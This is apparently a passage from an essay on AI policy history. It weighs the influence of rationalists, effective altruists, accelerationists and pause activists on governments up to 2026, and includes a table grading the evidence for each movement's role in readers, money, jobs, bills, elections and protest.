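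Both supporters and opponents of government controls on AI cited competition with China. Trump said he postponed the May order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", and Sacks believes that regulation would let China catch up, according to Fortune (2026). Hawks used the same rivalry to argue for keeping the best models and chips under control. The competition was just as intense in 2025, when the administration was dismissing safety, so it cannot explain the reversal, but it helps explain why neither side went further.

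### Failures and costs

The safety movements have failed to get their largest demands. No government has paused frontier AI or banned superintelligence. Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have forbidden unreasonably dangerous releases, and New York's legislators dropped a similar ban from the RAISE Act in an agreement with their governor. E/acc's supporters have achieved less. Their preferred policy did well in 2025 because of investors and companies that had wanted it anyway, and it then lost ground.

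The movements' success also brought a backlash, including the investors' campaign against SB 1047 and the super PAC network Leading the Future. Industry would have resisted regulation in any case, but the safety groups were easier to attack because they depended on a few donors, many with ties to Anthropic. By May 2026 the word "doomer" was enough to count against even an order about hacking, a practical concern for banks more than a philosophical one.

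A more serious charge is that people who feared AI helped to build it sooner. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was provoking a critic, but the history broadly supports his claim. Thiel met DeepMind's founders through Yudkowsky's institute, and other safety donors put money into OpenAI and Anthropic.

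Safety research may also have sped up commercial AI. In 2017, Christiano and his colleagues published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT pleasant to use. Christiano argued on LessWrong in 2023 that simpler methods worked nearly as well, so the research had sped up commercial AI only a little. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he was also well placed to judge.

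The movements probably brought forward the race between laboratories, though nobody can measure by how much. Google and Facebook were spending heavily on the same technology, and computing power was getting cheaper whatever the movements did. In the Mythos episode, Anthropic, a company with roots among effective altruists, warned the government about a dangerous model and withheld it from the public, but it had also built the model. OpenAI had a model with similar abilities soon afterwards, which reduces both the credit and the blame.

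### The four movements at each step

The table applies the standard for each step from the opening section, such as a surviving text for bills. "Documented" means that records or named participants establish the link. "Plausible" means that the timing and content fit, but another cause could explain the result. "Unsupported" means that no good evidence exists or that the attempt has failed so far. The column for effective accelerationists excludes investors who opposed regulation before the movement existed.

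| Step | Rationalists | Effective altruists | Effective accelerationists | Pause activists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Plausible: the AI Action Plan uses the term "AI control"; Vance read "AI 2027" but adopted nothing from it | Plausible: a commission urged Congress to race for AGI five months after Aschenbrenner's essay | Plausible: investors close to Trump took up the slogan, but nobody has traced an official text to the writers | Documented: MPs used PauseAI's notes in a debate, and one thanked the group |
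| Money | Plausible: Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's essays won over, supports many groups, though much of the money pays for research | Documented: CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy | Unsupported: the large sums came from investors with their own reasons to pay | Documented, on a tiny scale: a few donors keep PauseAI's lobbying going |
| Jobs | Documented: Christiano led AI safety at the US institute | Documented: Matheny brought Buchanan from CSET, and Buchanan helped to design the chip limits | Unsupported: Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios came from investment firms | Unsupported: no route into government |
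| Bills | Plausible: SB 53's clause on deceptive models resembles a paper posted on LessWrong | Documented: ARC Evals' safety plans became law in two states, with sponsors close to the movement | Unsupported: Alliance for the Future was one of many opponents of SB 1047 | Unsupported: the British government rejected ControlAI's bill |
| Elections | Unsupported: no campaign of their own | Unsupported: Flynn lost in 2022, and the results of 2026 followed the parties' fortunes | Unsupported: no known donor to Leading the Future came from the original circle | Unsupported: no committee |
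| Protest | Unsupported: the planned Washington march has about 1% of the pledges it needs | Plausible: the 2023 extinction statement may have encouraged Sunak to set up Britain's institute | Unsupported: no protests | Plausible: Google gave Britain's institute early access to a model after 63 politicians signed PauseAI UK's letter |
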